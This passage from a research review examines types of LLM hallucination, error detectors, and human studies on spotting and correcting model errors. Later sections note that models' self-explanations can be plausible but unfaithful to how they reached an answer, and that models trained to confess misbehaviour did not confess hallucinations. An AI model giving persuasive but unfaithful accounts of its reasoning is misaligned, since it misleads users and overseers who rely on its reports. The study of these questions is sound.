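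Methods that intervene while the model is generating its answer detected errors well but corrected few. They did fix some confabulations, and Kim and colleagues wonder whether these methods reach knowledge that prompts can't. One of them, NoVo, has a simpler explanation, because it chooses from a list of candidate answers that may already include the right one.

### Whether the gap follows from the definitions

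Kim and colleagues argue that defining a confabulation as an error that no tested rewording fixes does not guarantee that remedies will fail on confabulations and succeed on semantic illusions. They used the rewordings only to label the questions. The methods saw neither the rewordings nor the labels, and the gap between the two types also appears with methods that don't rephrase anything.

This rules out a leak of information, but not an effect of how the researchers selected the questions. Every semantic illusion has already produced a right answer at least once, and for the typical one, 13% to 17% of paraphrases succeed. A "remedy" that picked one of those paraphrases at random would therefore correct the typical semantic illusion at that rate, and would never correct a confabulation. Almost anything that disturbs the model's answer, including a change of decoding, should show some gap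 between the two types.

The 29.5% for semantic illusions is about twice this baseline, so the methods probably do more than change the answers at random. The baseline is rough, because it uses the median question and the average success rate could be higher. Kim and colleagues could settle this by running random paraphrasing as a fifteenth method.

The 3.9% for confabulations is less informative about the methods, because the models had already failed these questions hundreds of times. The 20% for outside knowledge is more informative, because the definition of a confabulation doesn't rule out correction by a new fact and so can't explain why most of them stayed wrong.

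### Four regimes and their detectors

Tong and colleagues offer a theory of which detector suits which error. They suppose that a prompt activates "keys", learned associations that each lead to an answer. The probability of an answer y is then a sum over the keys k:

P(y | prompt) = Σ P(k | prompt) × P(y | prompt, k)

An error can arise in either factor, which gives four regimes. The third column of the table roughly matches the four types in this reference.

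| Regime | What goes wrong | Closest type | Suggested detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge deficit | Even the right key leaves the answers about equally likely | Uncertain guess (HK−, HC−) | Uncertainty or internal states |
| Wrong knowledge | The right key leads to a wrong answer | Uninformed guess (HK−, HC+) | Outside evidence |
| Context distraction | The prompt favours a wrong key | Certainty misalignment, or hesitation if the keys are close | Perturbation |
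| Unstable inference | Several keys are about equally likely | Hesitation (HK+, HC−) | Uncertainty or internal states |

They then estimated how common each regime is on several benchmarks and compared these estimates with the AUROC of each family of detectors. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and DROP consists of questions about a supplied passage. For all families except perturbation, the table gives the best method in each column. The regime shares don't quite add up to 100%.

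| | ScientistQA, known facts | ScientistQA, all | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge deficit | 15% | 43% | 37% | 21% | 24% |
| Wrong knowledge | 0% | 5% | 48% | 7% | 9% |
| Context distraction | 57% | 35% | 11% | 47% | 57% |
| Unstable inference | 26% | 15% | 2% | 20% | 10% |
| **AUROC:** perturbation | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Internal states | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
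| Uncertainty | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Outside evidence | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Some of these results fit the theory. Perturbation works less well on ScientistQA when the researchers include questions whose facts the model doesn't know. On GSM8K, where an error can build up over many steps, removing one keyword reveals less. Combining perturbation with another family of methods raised the AUROC there to 0.82.

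TriviaQA doesn't fit. Only 11% of its errors are context distractions, the regime that perturbation should suit, and 85% involve missing or wrong knowledge. Yet perturbation had its highest score there and easily beat outside evidence. Either perturbation detects something besides misleading keywords, or the regime labels are poor. One reason to doubt the labels is that they attribute 15% of the errors in the "known facts" column to a lack of knowledge. Tong and colleagues also warn that the labelling rules differ by benchmark and that the shares aren't strictly comparable.

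Users also can't choose a detector based on the labels. Researchers assign the labels afterwards, by testing the model's knowledge and generating repeated answers, and they need to know the right answer to do this. The perturbation detector had an advantage over semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT because it was trained on answers already marked right or wrong.

### Whether models hold a signal that separates right from wrong

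All detectors that rely on the model alone assume that something inside it differs between right and wrong answers. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) doubt that this difference is large enough. They argue that models have become more accurate on factual questions mostly by storing more facts, and much less by getting better at telling what they know from what they don't.

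Yona and colleagues base their argument on the difference between calibration and discrimination. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but you can't tell from its confidence which answers are wrong. Removing errors requires discrimination, which is measured by AUROC. In the studies they reviewed, AUROC was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

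They simulated a model that gets 25% of questions wrong. Cutting its errors to 5% meant withholding 52% of the right answers at an AUROC of 0.71 and about 28% at 0.85. The loss became negligible only at 0.95 or more. The figures fit a target of 5% of all questions, including those the model declines. At an AUROC of 0.71, the model would then give 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions, so about 12% of the answers it gave would be wrong.

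Yona and colleagues also point out that truthfulness probes generalise poorly, that models make some errors confidently, and that in one experiment models trained to confess to misbehaviour didn't learn to confess to hallucinations. They conclude from this that even a model's internal states often lack the information needed to recognise an error.

Confident errors show only that a model's output probabilities can fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. Probes use activations instead, and Simhi and colleagues, whose earlier paper is among those cited for confident errors, found that probes lost little performance on these cases. The activations of the small models they tested therefore carry some usable signal.

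The signal may still be too weak to be useful. Simhi and colleagues used balanced samples to test how well probes transfer, but models get only about 5% of known TriviaQA questions wrong. Suppose a probe flags 80% of errors and 10% of right answers. Among 1,000 known questions with 50 errors, it would flag 40 errors and 95 right answers, so about 70% of its warnings would be false alarms. Yona and colleagues describe this drawback.

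The probe results also do little to weaken their claim about generalisation, because a new prompt is a much easier test than a new subject. The perturbation detector is a stronger challenge. It transferred to new subjects, and its AUROC of 0.949 on TriviaQA is close to the level at which Yona and colleagues expect the drawback to become negligible. But it used labelled training data and a second candidate answer, and nobody has yet shown similar results for open questions put to frontier models.

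Yona and colleagues propose a way around the problem called metacognition. A model would express as much doubt as it internally has, instead of choosing between answering and refusing. It would say "I am confident" when it would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" when it might not. A model with access to search could use the same signal to decide when to look something up. This approach requires the model to report its own uncertainty, which is easier than recognising whether it is right.

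The proposal would help with hesitations and uncertain guesses, where the model is uncertain but the reader can't see it. It wouldn't help with a certainty misalignment, because a model that puts 95% on Sydney would faithfully report high confidence. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can fix them. That is right for an uninformed guess, but in a certainty misalignment the model already has the knowledge. Post-training also makes models more certain of their wrong answers, which may limit the proposal's benefit by leaving less uncertainty to report.

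## What a person needs in order to correct each type

A reader can roughly gauge a model's certainty by asking the question again and seeing whether the answer changes. But which correction will work depends mainly on the model's knowledge, which a reader can rarely establish without already having the right answer. Most corrections therefore need an outside source. In experiments, people who saw only the model's reply could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and search results helped them less than one might expect.

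### Cues and corrections

Someone who doubts an answer can ask again in other words, supply a source, or leave the question open. In the table, E marks cells that rest on experiments with models, D marks cells that follow from how researchers define the type, and I marks inferences.

| Type | What the reader can notice | Ask again in other words | Supply a source | Leave the question open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
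| Certainty misalignment (HK+, HC+) | Same answer on nearly every repeat (D) | Can bring out the right answer (E) | Works more often than for missing knowledge (E) | Gives up an answer the model has (D) |
| Hesitation (HK+, HC−) | Answers change between repeats (D) | Can bring out the right answer (E) | Works more often than for missing knowledge (E) | Gives up an answer the model has (D) |
| Uninformed guess (HK−, HC+) | Same answer on nearly every repeat (D) | Doesn't help (D) | Works sometimes (E) | Best choice without a source (I) |
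| Uncertain guess (HK−, HC−) | Answers change between repeats (D) | Brings out more wrong answers, which may warn the reader (I) | Works sometimes (E) | Best choice without a source (I) |

Kim and colleagues found that methods using outside knowledge corrected a larger share of semantic illusions than of confabulations. They didn't separate these errors by internal certainty, so pairs of rows share the same results. The figures don't show how well a person with a source would do, because the study tested automated methods.

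The cues in the table depend only on the model's certainty, but the correction depends almost entirely on whether the model knows the answer. A user who gets "Sydney" five times in a row can tell that the model is certain, but not whether a plainer question would produce "Canberra". If it does, the user still needs to check an atlas to choose between the two answers. If every wording gives "Sydney", the answer could be right, an uninformed guess, or a certainty misalignment that the user hasn't yet found the wording to correct.

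Rewording is therefore more useful for detecting errors than for correcting them. It also detects them better than repeating the same prompt does, because a certainty misalignment can persist through any number of repeats and disappear when the wording changes. Kim and colleagues recommend that researchers try other phrasings before adding outside knowledge. That makes sense for a researcher who has the reference answers and can see which phrasing worked. A user without a reference answer should probably check a source as soon as two wordings produce different answers.

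Adding "If uncertain, say: I don't know" to the question is another easy check for uncertainty, though doubt may appear in only some of the replies.

### Dividing a limited number of checks

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 20 are wrong, 14 of them given with low certainty and 6 with high certainty. Suppose also that a reviewer has time to check 25 answers, can see a certainty score for each one, and recognises every error they check.

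| Which 25 answers the reviewer checks | Low-certainty errors caught | High-certainty errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 25 least certain, best case | 14 | 0 | 6, all confident |
| 25 at random, on average | 3.5 | 1.5 | 15, of which 4.5 confident |
| The 20 least certain, best case, plus 5 at random from the other 80 | 14 | 0.4 | 5.6, all confident |

Checking by certainty catches nearly three times as many errors as checking at random, so it is the better use of most of the checking time. But it catches none of the confident errors. Six of the 75 unchecked answers are still wrong, all stated with high certainty, and neither the score nor another round of sampling will identify them.

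The best case is also optimistic, because right answers can have low certainty. If 30 right answers scored as low as the 14 wrong ones, the 25 checks would be spread over 44 answers and catch about 8 errors on average, which is still more than the 5 from random checking. The advantage would shrink towards zero for a model whose certainty hardly separates right answers from wrong ones, as seemed true of semantic entropy on some post-trained models.

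The reviewer loses little by reserving a few checks for confident answers. With the five random checks in the last row, the reviewer finds a confident error in only about one batch in three. Over 20 similar batches, though, the reviewer would check 100 of the more certain answers and find seven or eight errors, which gives a rough error rate for the answers that nobody checked. If some answers matter more than others, it is better to use the reserved checks on the confident answers that would do the most harm if wrong. Either way, the reviewer should compare the chosen answers with a source, since asking the model again will mostly produce the same reply.

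### How well people judge a reply alone

Most users see no certainty score and have to judge from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's judgements with the model's own confidence. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

The two main experiments had 301 participants in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions. For multiple choice, the researchers measured the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to the letter it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned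 to "true".

The table gives the AUROC first and the calibration error second. A higher AUROC is better, and so is a lower calibration error.

| Model | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary replies | People, hedges matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 / 0.10 | 0.59 / 0.26 | 0.69 / 0.15 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 / 0.15 | 0.60 / 0.29 | 0.65 / 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 / 0.14 | 0.59 / 0.17 | 0.69 / 0.11 |

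With ordinary replies, people told right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. The replies therefore left out much of what readers could have learned from the model's probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by trusting the model too much. Those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were no better at spotting the model's errors on that topic.

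The last column comes from an experiment in which Steyvers and colleagues had the models write replies that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, at three lengths. People's confidence closely followed how sure the reply sounded. It also rose with length, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long replies and 0.57 for replies of about nine words that contained only the answer and a hedge. Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the hedges without regard to the model's confidence.

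Asking the model to hedge sometimes changed its answer as well as its tone. When GPT-3.5 was told to sound unsure about a correct physics answer, one of its short replies ended by saying that a wrong option was correct.

To estimate the effect of honest hedging, the researchers kept only the ratings where the assigned hedge happened to match the model's confidence. They chose the cutoffs for "low", "medium" and "high" that worked best on the same data, so the results in the last column probably look slightly better than they should. For GPT-3.5, the average over all the cutoffs they tried was an AUROC of 0.65 and a calibration error of 0.20, still better than with ordinary replies.

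Knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help people correct it. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they repeated it. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Hedges matched to the model's confidence didn't improve their answers either. Participants mostly lacked the specialist knowledge the questions required, and they had no source to consult.

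This study varies the model's certainty but not its knowledge, so it comes closest to separating the two high-certainty types from the two low-certainty types. However, its scores combine confident and uncertain errors. Hedges that match the model's certainty should help with uncertain errors, but opening a reply with "I am sure" would make a certainty misalignment or an uninformed guess more believable. The researchers also selected questions to cover all levels of confidence, which made the sets harder than usual. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% in the larger sample they came from.

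### Search results

Giving people a source helps only moderately. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 adults in the United States rated answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Each person saw three genuine answers, three with a minor falsehood and three with a major one. One group saw only the answers, another also saw the top three Google results for the question, and the third had to run a search themselves.

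| Answer | No search results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor falsehood | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major falsehood | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Search results roughly doubled the gap between people's ratings of genuine answers and minor falsehoods, from 0.32 points to 0.62 when the researchers supplied the results and 0.74 when people searched for themselves. People still rated minor falsehoods as fairly accurate, well above the midpoint of the scale, even though about 91% of the searches returned at least one correct answer. Readers given a short list of links have to work out which detail of the answer conflicts with which page, and that is hardest when most of the answer is right.

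Running the search themselves didn't help people spot falsehoods any better than reading the supplied results, but it did make them rate genuine answers higher and feel surer of those ratings. Ordinary users may get less from search than these participants did, because the experiment required each person to search and upload a screenshot.

The study by Nahar and colleagues doesn't isolate any of the four types. They asked GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 to write the falsehoods. A different model wrote the genuine answer to each question, so the study doesn't show whether the model that wrote a falsehood knew the right answer. The falsehoods also have no relevant certainty level, because the models were asked to write them.

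### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlighting could spare readers some of that work by showing them which passage to compare with the source. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. Participants saw a question, an answer with deliberate errors, and a source text they were told to treat as accurate. They rated the plain answer first and then six marked-up versions, which used colours or numbers to show how well each phrase or term agreed with the source.

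Participants in both experiments liked coloured phrases best, but the evidence that markings make checking easier is mixed. In the first experiment, where half of an answer about Beyoncé's films was wrong, participants rated three of the six designs easier to check than the plain text (4.7 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale, against 4.3). In the second, which used medical and workplace questions, no design was rated significantly easier to check and two were rated lower. Numbers attached to individual terms got the lowest rating, 3.6 against 4.8 for the plain text. Do and colleagues suggest that the larger number of marked terms overwhelmed people.

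Trust in the system rose with nearly every design, from 2.6 to between 3.2 and 3.6 in the first experiment. People may reasonably trust a system more when it points out its own mistakes, even when half the answer is wrong. Trust fell among the few participants who had initially thought the answer accurate (17 in one experiment and 13 in the other). The researchers see this as a sign that the markings bring trust closer to what the system deserves. But the group was very small, and regression towards the mean could produce the same pattern, because people who start with unusually high ratings tend to give lower ones later.

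Neither experiment counted how many errors people caught or isolated a certainty type. The markings came from a comparison with a correct text, not from the model's probabilities. If a reliable text is available, such markings could flag a certainty misalignment or an uninformed guess as easily as a hesitation. Colours based on the model's own certainty would leave both confident types unmarked.

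### Experts and invented citations

Even experts can overlook errors they aren't looking for. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, studied ten scientists recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center, with 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each scientist chose three of their own papers and wrote 12 questions about them. A system built on Mixtral, an open model, answered the questions using passages it retrieved from the papers. In two-hour sessions, the scientists first commented freely on the answers, then reviewed them again with a checklist of error types.

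Without the checklist, all ten scientists noticed places where the system had misinterpreted a paper. One also objected that an answer about diffractive optics covered reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion but left out diffraction, the principle these optics work on. But only one scientist noticed invented citation details, after spotting a mistake in their own name. With the checklist, eight found such errors according to the study's table, although its text names only five.

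The scientists' expertise seems to have led them to focus on the science, where they could compare the answer with what they remembered. Nobody remembers every page number or DOI (the permanent identifier of a publication), so someone has to look them up to find these errors. A person can catch some of them without expertise. In an earlier phase of the project, for example, the system cited page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of a paper with four tables.

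The checklist may not account for all of the improvement, because it always came second, when the scientists were also rereading the answers, and no comparison group reread them without it. It made little difference for some other fabrications, such as made-up numbers, which one scientist noticed without the checklist and none noticed with it. The counts also cover only how many scientists noticed an error type at least once, so they don't measure what share of the invented citations the scientists found.

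Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't measure the model's certainty, so their study doesn't isolate one type of hallucination. A checklist still has an advantage for confident errors because it doesn't rely on signs of doubt. A reviewer who must look up every citation would check one the model gave with 95% certainty as readily as one it gave with 40%.

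## Whether explanations help people tell the types apart

Explanations sometimes help people judge whether a model's answer is wrong, but there is almost no evidence on whether they help people tell one type of error from another. A limited literature search found no experiment that sorted a model's errors by both certainty and knowledge and then tested people with and without explanations. The existing studies measure narrower things, and most count how often people accept wrong answers, so they are only indirect evidence about the four types.

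### Three separate judgements

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Sydney" and adds a paragraph explaining why. The reader might want to know whether the answer is wrong, whether the model was certain of it, and whether the model had the knowledge to answer correctly. The reader can check the first in an atlas, but the other two depend on how the model behaves beyond this reply.

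Someone can be good at one of these judgements and bad at the others. An Australian knows that "Sydney" is the wrong answer for the country's capital, but can't tell from the reply whether the model gave it a probability of 95% or 45%. Someone who has never heard of Canberra could correctly conclude from ten identical replies that the model is certain, without suspecting an error.

An explanation can help with the first judgement if it contains claims the reader can check, but with the other two only if it contains information about the model itself.

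### The false trust experiment

Palod, Biswas and Khambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the first judgement. They gave high-school graduates eight problems each in mathematics, physics and chemistry from India's engineering entrance exam. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problem. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, which was right on four of the eight. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each right judgement.

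The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw R1's reasoning trace, the text the model writes before it answers, and a third saw a summary of that trace. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the explanations for the last two groups.

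False trust is the share of the answers a person accepted that are in fact wrong:

False trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

The "gap" column below is the difference between the two acceptance rates. It shows how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
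| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only arguments for and against an answer help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this conclusion for traces. People who saw a trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was as large with traces as with arguments for and against.

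The one-sided explanation fits the conclusion better, because acceptance rose for both right and wrong answers. But it rose more for right answers (about 14 points) than for wrong ones (about 4). According to the paper's introduction, traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but false trust was actually highest with the answer alone.

Most of these comparisons remain unsettled. Palod and colleagues tested each of the other conditions only against arguments for and against, so they never tested traces against the answer alone. Only the one-sided explanation significantly changed the odds of accepting a wrong answer, which were 1.7 times as high (p = 0.017). Only the answer-only condition differed significantly in overall accuracy (p = 0.032). Each result is one of four comparisons on the same outcome, and neither would be significant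 after a standard correction for multiple comparisons, which would lower the threshold to 0.0125. People accepted 46.9% of wrong answers when shown arguments for and against and 54.2% when shown the answer alone, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.156).

A rough calculation from the published rates gives the missing estimates for traces. Compared with the answer alone, traces have an effect of about 15 points on right answers, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 28. Their effect on wrong answers is about zero, but the interval runs from −14 to +14, so traces could make people noticeably better or worse at rejecting errors. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because each person judged several answers.

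False trust also depends on how often the model is right. The study was designed so that R1 was wrong on half the problems. If the model had been right 90% of the time, and people had still accepted right and wrong answers at the rates they did in the study, false trust would have been between 7% and 9% in every condition.

Results varied with how much people said they knew, though the groups were small. Before seeing R1's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. Among those who thought they might solve it, false trust was lowest with arguments for and against (36%, compared with 51% for the answer alone). Among those who couldn't solve it, false trust was slightly lower with the trace (44%) than with arguments for and against (46%). People who said they knew the solution judged 80% of answers correctly when they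 saw only the answer and 62% when they saw arguments for and against. That drop may be chance, but a list of objections could plausibly make someone doubt a correct answer.

Participants also said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes in 83% of responses to the one-sided explanations, even though V3 had written those explanations from the question and answer without seeing R1's reasoning. They said yes in 57% of responses to R1's actual trace. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they didn't, they accepted it 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time. People gave this rating after their verdict, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

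These results reveal little about the types, because Palod and colleagues didn't measure R1's certainty or ask it the same problems in other words. Any of its errors could belong to any type. Classifying errors by knowledge is also harder for a long calculation than for a question about a capital city. V3 had no access to R1's probabilities, so readers couldn't have learned from its explanations how certain R1 was.

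### Contrasting arguments, sources and inconsistencies

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) had already tested showing people both sides. In the study, 80 crowdworkers checked claims with the help of a language model or a search engine. Those who read the model's explanations were about as accurate as those who used the search engine, and faster, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. This over-reliance fell when the model gave reasons both for and against the claim, but people were still not significantly more accurate than those who used the search engine. Showing explanations and search results together was no better than showing search results alone. With about 16 people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

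Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied sources as well as explanations. (A different Kim and colleagues developed the re-elicitation test.) They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Participants treated contradictions within a reply as a warning sign and looked for sources to confirm the details.

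The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 people, who answered difficult questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. They varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or absent.

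The experiment didn't measure certainty, so what follows is an inference. Sources should help with all four types, like detectors that use outside evidence, while inconsistencies should help with only some.

Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital gives Sydney a probability of 45% and Canberra 40%. It answers "Sydney", but a few sentences later it might add that the federal parliament has met in Canberra since 1927. A reader who notices the contradiction has a reason to check the answer. A model that gives Sydney 95% is more likely to write an explanation consistent with Sydney. Inconsistencies should therefore mainly help readers detect uncertain errors (hesitations and uncertain guesses).

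Certainty misalignments may be an exception. Even though the model was certain of its wrong answer, a long explanation may bring up facts about the right answer that contradict "Sydney". An explanation can't expose an uninformed guess this way, because the model has no correct fact about the capital to bring up. Researchers could test this fairly simply by counting contradictions in explanations of errors they had already sorted by type.

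Kim, Vaughan and colleagues used inconsistencies that arose naturally in the responses instead of adding them at random. The questions that produced them may also have differed from the rest in other ways, for example by having less believable wrong answers, so the inconsistencies may not explain all of the drop in reliance.

Explanations and sources also made people less likely to ask a follow-up question. When an answer is persuasive, people may therefore miss uncertainty that one more question would have revealed.

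### When people can see the model's certainty

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, came closer to testing the types, because they varied the model's certainty as well as its correctness. Their 208 participants acted as fact-checkers. For each of eight claims, participants saw a verdict of true or false from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, and the model's certainty as a percentage. They could also open the two documents the model had based its verdict on, and then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

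One group saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty. The control group saw text that only repeated the verdict and the percentage. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. The model judged this false with 31% certainty. The verdict explanation quoted a passage on how a well-placed windmill could generate that much energy in three years or less. The uncertainty explanation listed a passage that raised the model's certainty by contradicting the claim, and phrases that lowered it by matching the claim's wording.

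The table shows how often people used the verdict.

| Kind of verdict | No explanation | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| High certainty (above 50%) | 64.5% | 65.6% | 57.9% |
| Low certainty (below 50%) | 43.8% | 50.0% | 45.7% |

People used correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones in every group, and they used high-certainty verdicts more than low-certainty ones. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often people used the verdicts, or how strongly they responded to correctness or certainty. People who read about the model's uncertainty responded to it least, using high-certainty verdicts 12 points more often than low-certainty ones, compared with 21 points in the group without explanations. That difference may well be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that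 explaining uncertainty in words works better than giving a number. Some participants also found the uncertainty explanations confusing.

The main results give the effects of correctness and certainty separately, so we can only estimate how often people used verdicts that were both wrong and highly certain, the most relevant case here. If the two effects simply add up, people used about 44% of the confident wrong verdicts and 28% of the uncertain wrong ones. This fits the earlier worry that showing certainty makes confident errors more believable, but each combination of correctness and certainty covered just two claims.

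Participants cited the documents as a basis for 68% of their decisions, the explanations for 52%, and the certainty score for 31%. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues report that participants in the Theta experiment clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. Checking was probably easier in the newer study because the documents opened inside the task window, and the fact-checking role may also have made people more careful.

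Explanations seem to have replaced some of this checking. In the group without explanations, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% in the two groups with explanations. These two groups still didn't use significantly more wrong verdicts, perhaps because their explanations quoted the documents, which made mistakes easier to notice than they would be in an explanation without quotes.

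The screen displayed the model's certainty, so the study tests whether participants use that information, not whether they can recognise certainty in a reply. It also doesn't test whether they can judge what the model knows. The model had the relevant documents in its prompt, so a wrong verdict could come from misreading them, regardless of what knowledge its weights contained.

### Predicting what a model will say

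Certainty and knowledge both concern what a model would do on another occasion, so people who can predict a model's answers to new questions have part of the skill needed to tell the types apart.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested this kind of prediction. They showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked how GPT-4 would answer a changed version. "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" Participants predicted first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, then with it.

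With the explanations, participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Because the explanations always came in the second phase, some of the change might also come from practice or from looking at similar questions again.

Explanations improved people's accuracy for five of the seven ways of changing the questions, by one to six points. They made no difference for one and lowered accuracy by two points for the other. These results are less consistent than the paper's abstract suggests, since it reports that explanations consistently improved accuracy for both people and language models acting as judges. The language models gained much more than people did, about 15 points for the stronger judge and 30 for the weaker one. But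 their predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time, so their gains are weak evidence of what a person would learn from an explanation.

Participants' written comments show why the same explanation can help with one question and mislead on the next. An explanation helped when it stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the new question. One explanation mentioned school lunch programmes, and a participant used this to predict GPT-4's answer about how many students get lunch. Explanations were less useful when the new question changed a condition they didn't cover. Some drew attention to an irrelevant detail. One participant read that being a mail carrier is less dangerous than some other jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this example to illustrate how a persuasive detail can lead someone to abandon a correct prediction.

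These predictions differ somewhat from those needed to identify a type, because most of the changed questions asked something new, whereas the re-elicitation test rewords the same question. The results are still discouraging, because an explanation that makes people much more confident in predicting a model's behaviour but hardly more accurate could also make them confident about the wrong type.

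### Why an explanation may not reveal the type

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes plausible explanations, which sound convincing or resemble human reasoning, from faithful ones, which accurately describe how the model reached its decision. Models' explanations of their own answers are often very plausible, partly because developers train models to be coherent and helpful, but it is much less clear whether the explanations are faithful.

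If a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia and is then asked to explain, it is likely to give reasons for Sydney. It may write that Sydney is the country's largest city and a centre of government and business. That explanation would fit whether the model gave "Sydney" a probability of 95% or 45%, and whether or not it could produce "Canberra" under another prompt.

A model may have some information about its own certainty when it explains an answer. Its attention heads can draw on activations from earlier tokens, and probes can find some signal in those activations that separates right answers from wrong ones. Herrewijnen and colleagues may therefore go too far when they argue that models lack access to the internal process behind their outputs, and that self-explanations are thus unlikely to involve real introspection. But nothing guarantees that the explanation will reflect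 this information, and training a model to sound helpful may make that less likely.

Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. If a model explains its reasoning before answering, it predicts the answer partly from that explanation. A model that was uncertain under a plain prompt could then answer correctly, or give a wrong answer with more certainty. The explanation would describe the new answer, so it would be a poor guide to what the model would have done without explaining.

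Even a perfectly faithful explanation wouldn't show whether the model had the relevant knowledge. It describes one run under one prompt, but a certainty misalignment differs from an uninformed guess in what the model would answer under other prompts. For example, an accurate account of Llama's "Arctic fox" error might describe a strong association between Greenland and foxes without mentioning that an ordinary prompt produces "polar bear".

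A reasoning trace is a more promising place to look for hesitation than an explanation written afterwards, because it comes before the answer and could show the model weighing several candidates. But signs of doubt in a trace may not mean that the model is uncertain of its answer. In the example that Palod and colleagues print, R1 solves an integral correctly, but partway through its trace is the line "But wait: Is that property always valid?" R1 then checks the step and confirms it, and the trace later includes a reminder to be cautious. A reader who took these lines as signs of uncertainty might distrust a correct answer.

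The summary of the same trace contains none of these pauses, just a clean sequence of steps and the result. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users summaries instead of full traces, according to Palod and colleagues. If a trace did contain useful evidence of uncertainty, a summary could remove it.

Checking whether an explanation is faithful is also difficult, for reasons related to the four types. A common test is to remove the words that the explanation identifies as important and see whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that this assumes the model behaves consistently, although its answers can vary between runs and removing a comma can change them. If the model is uncertain, its answer might have changed anyway. In an error despite knowledge, a small edit to the prompt might produce the right answer even if the removed words had nothing to do with the mistake.

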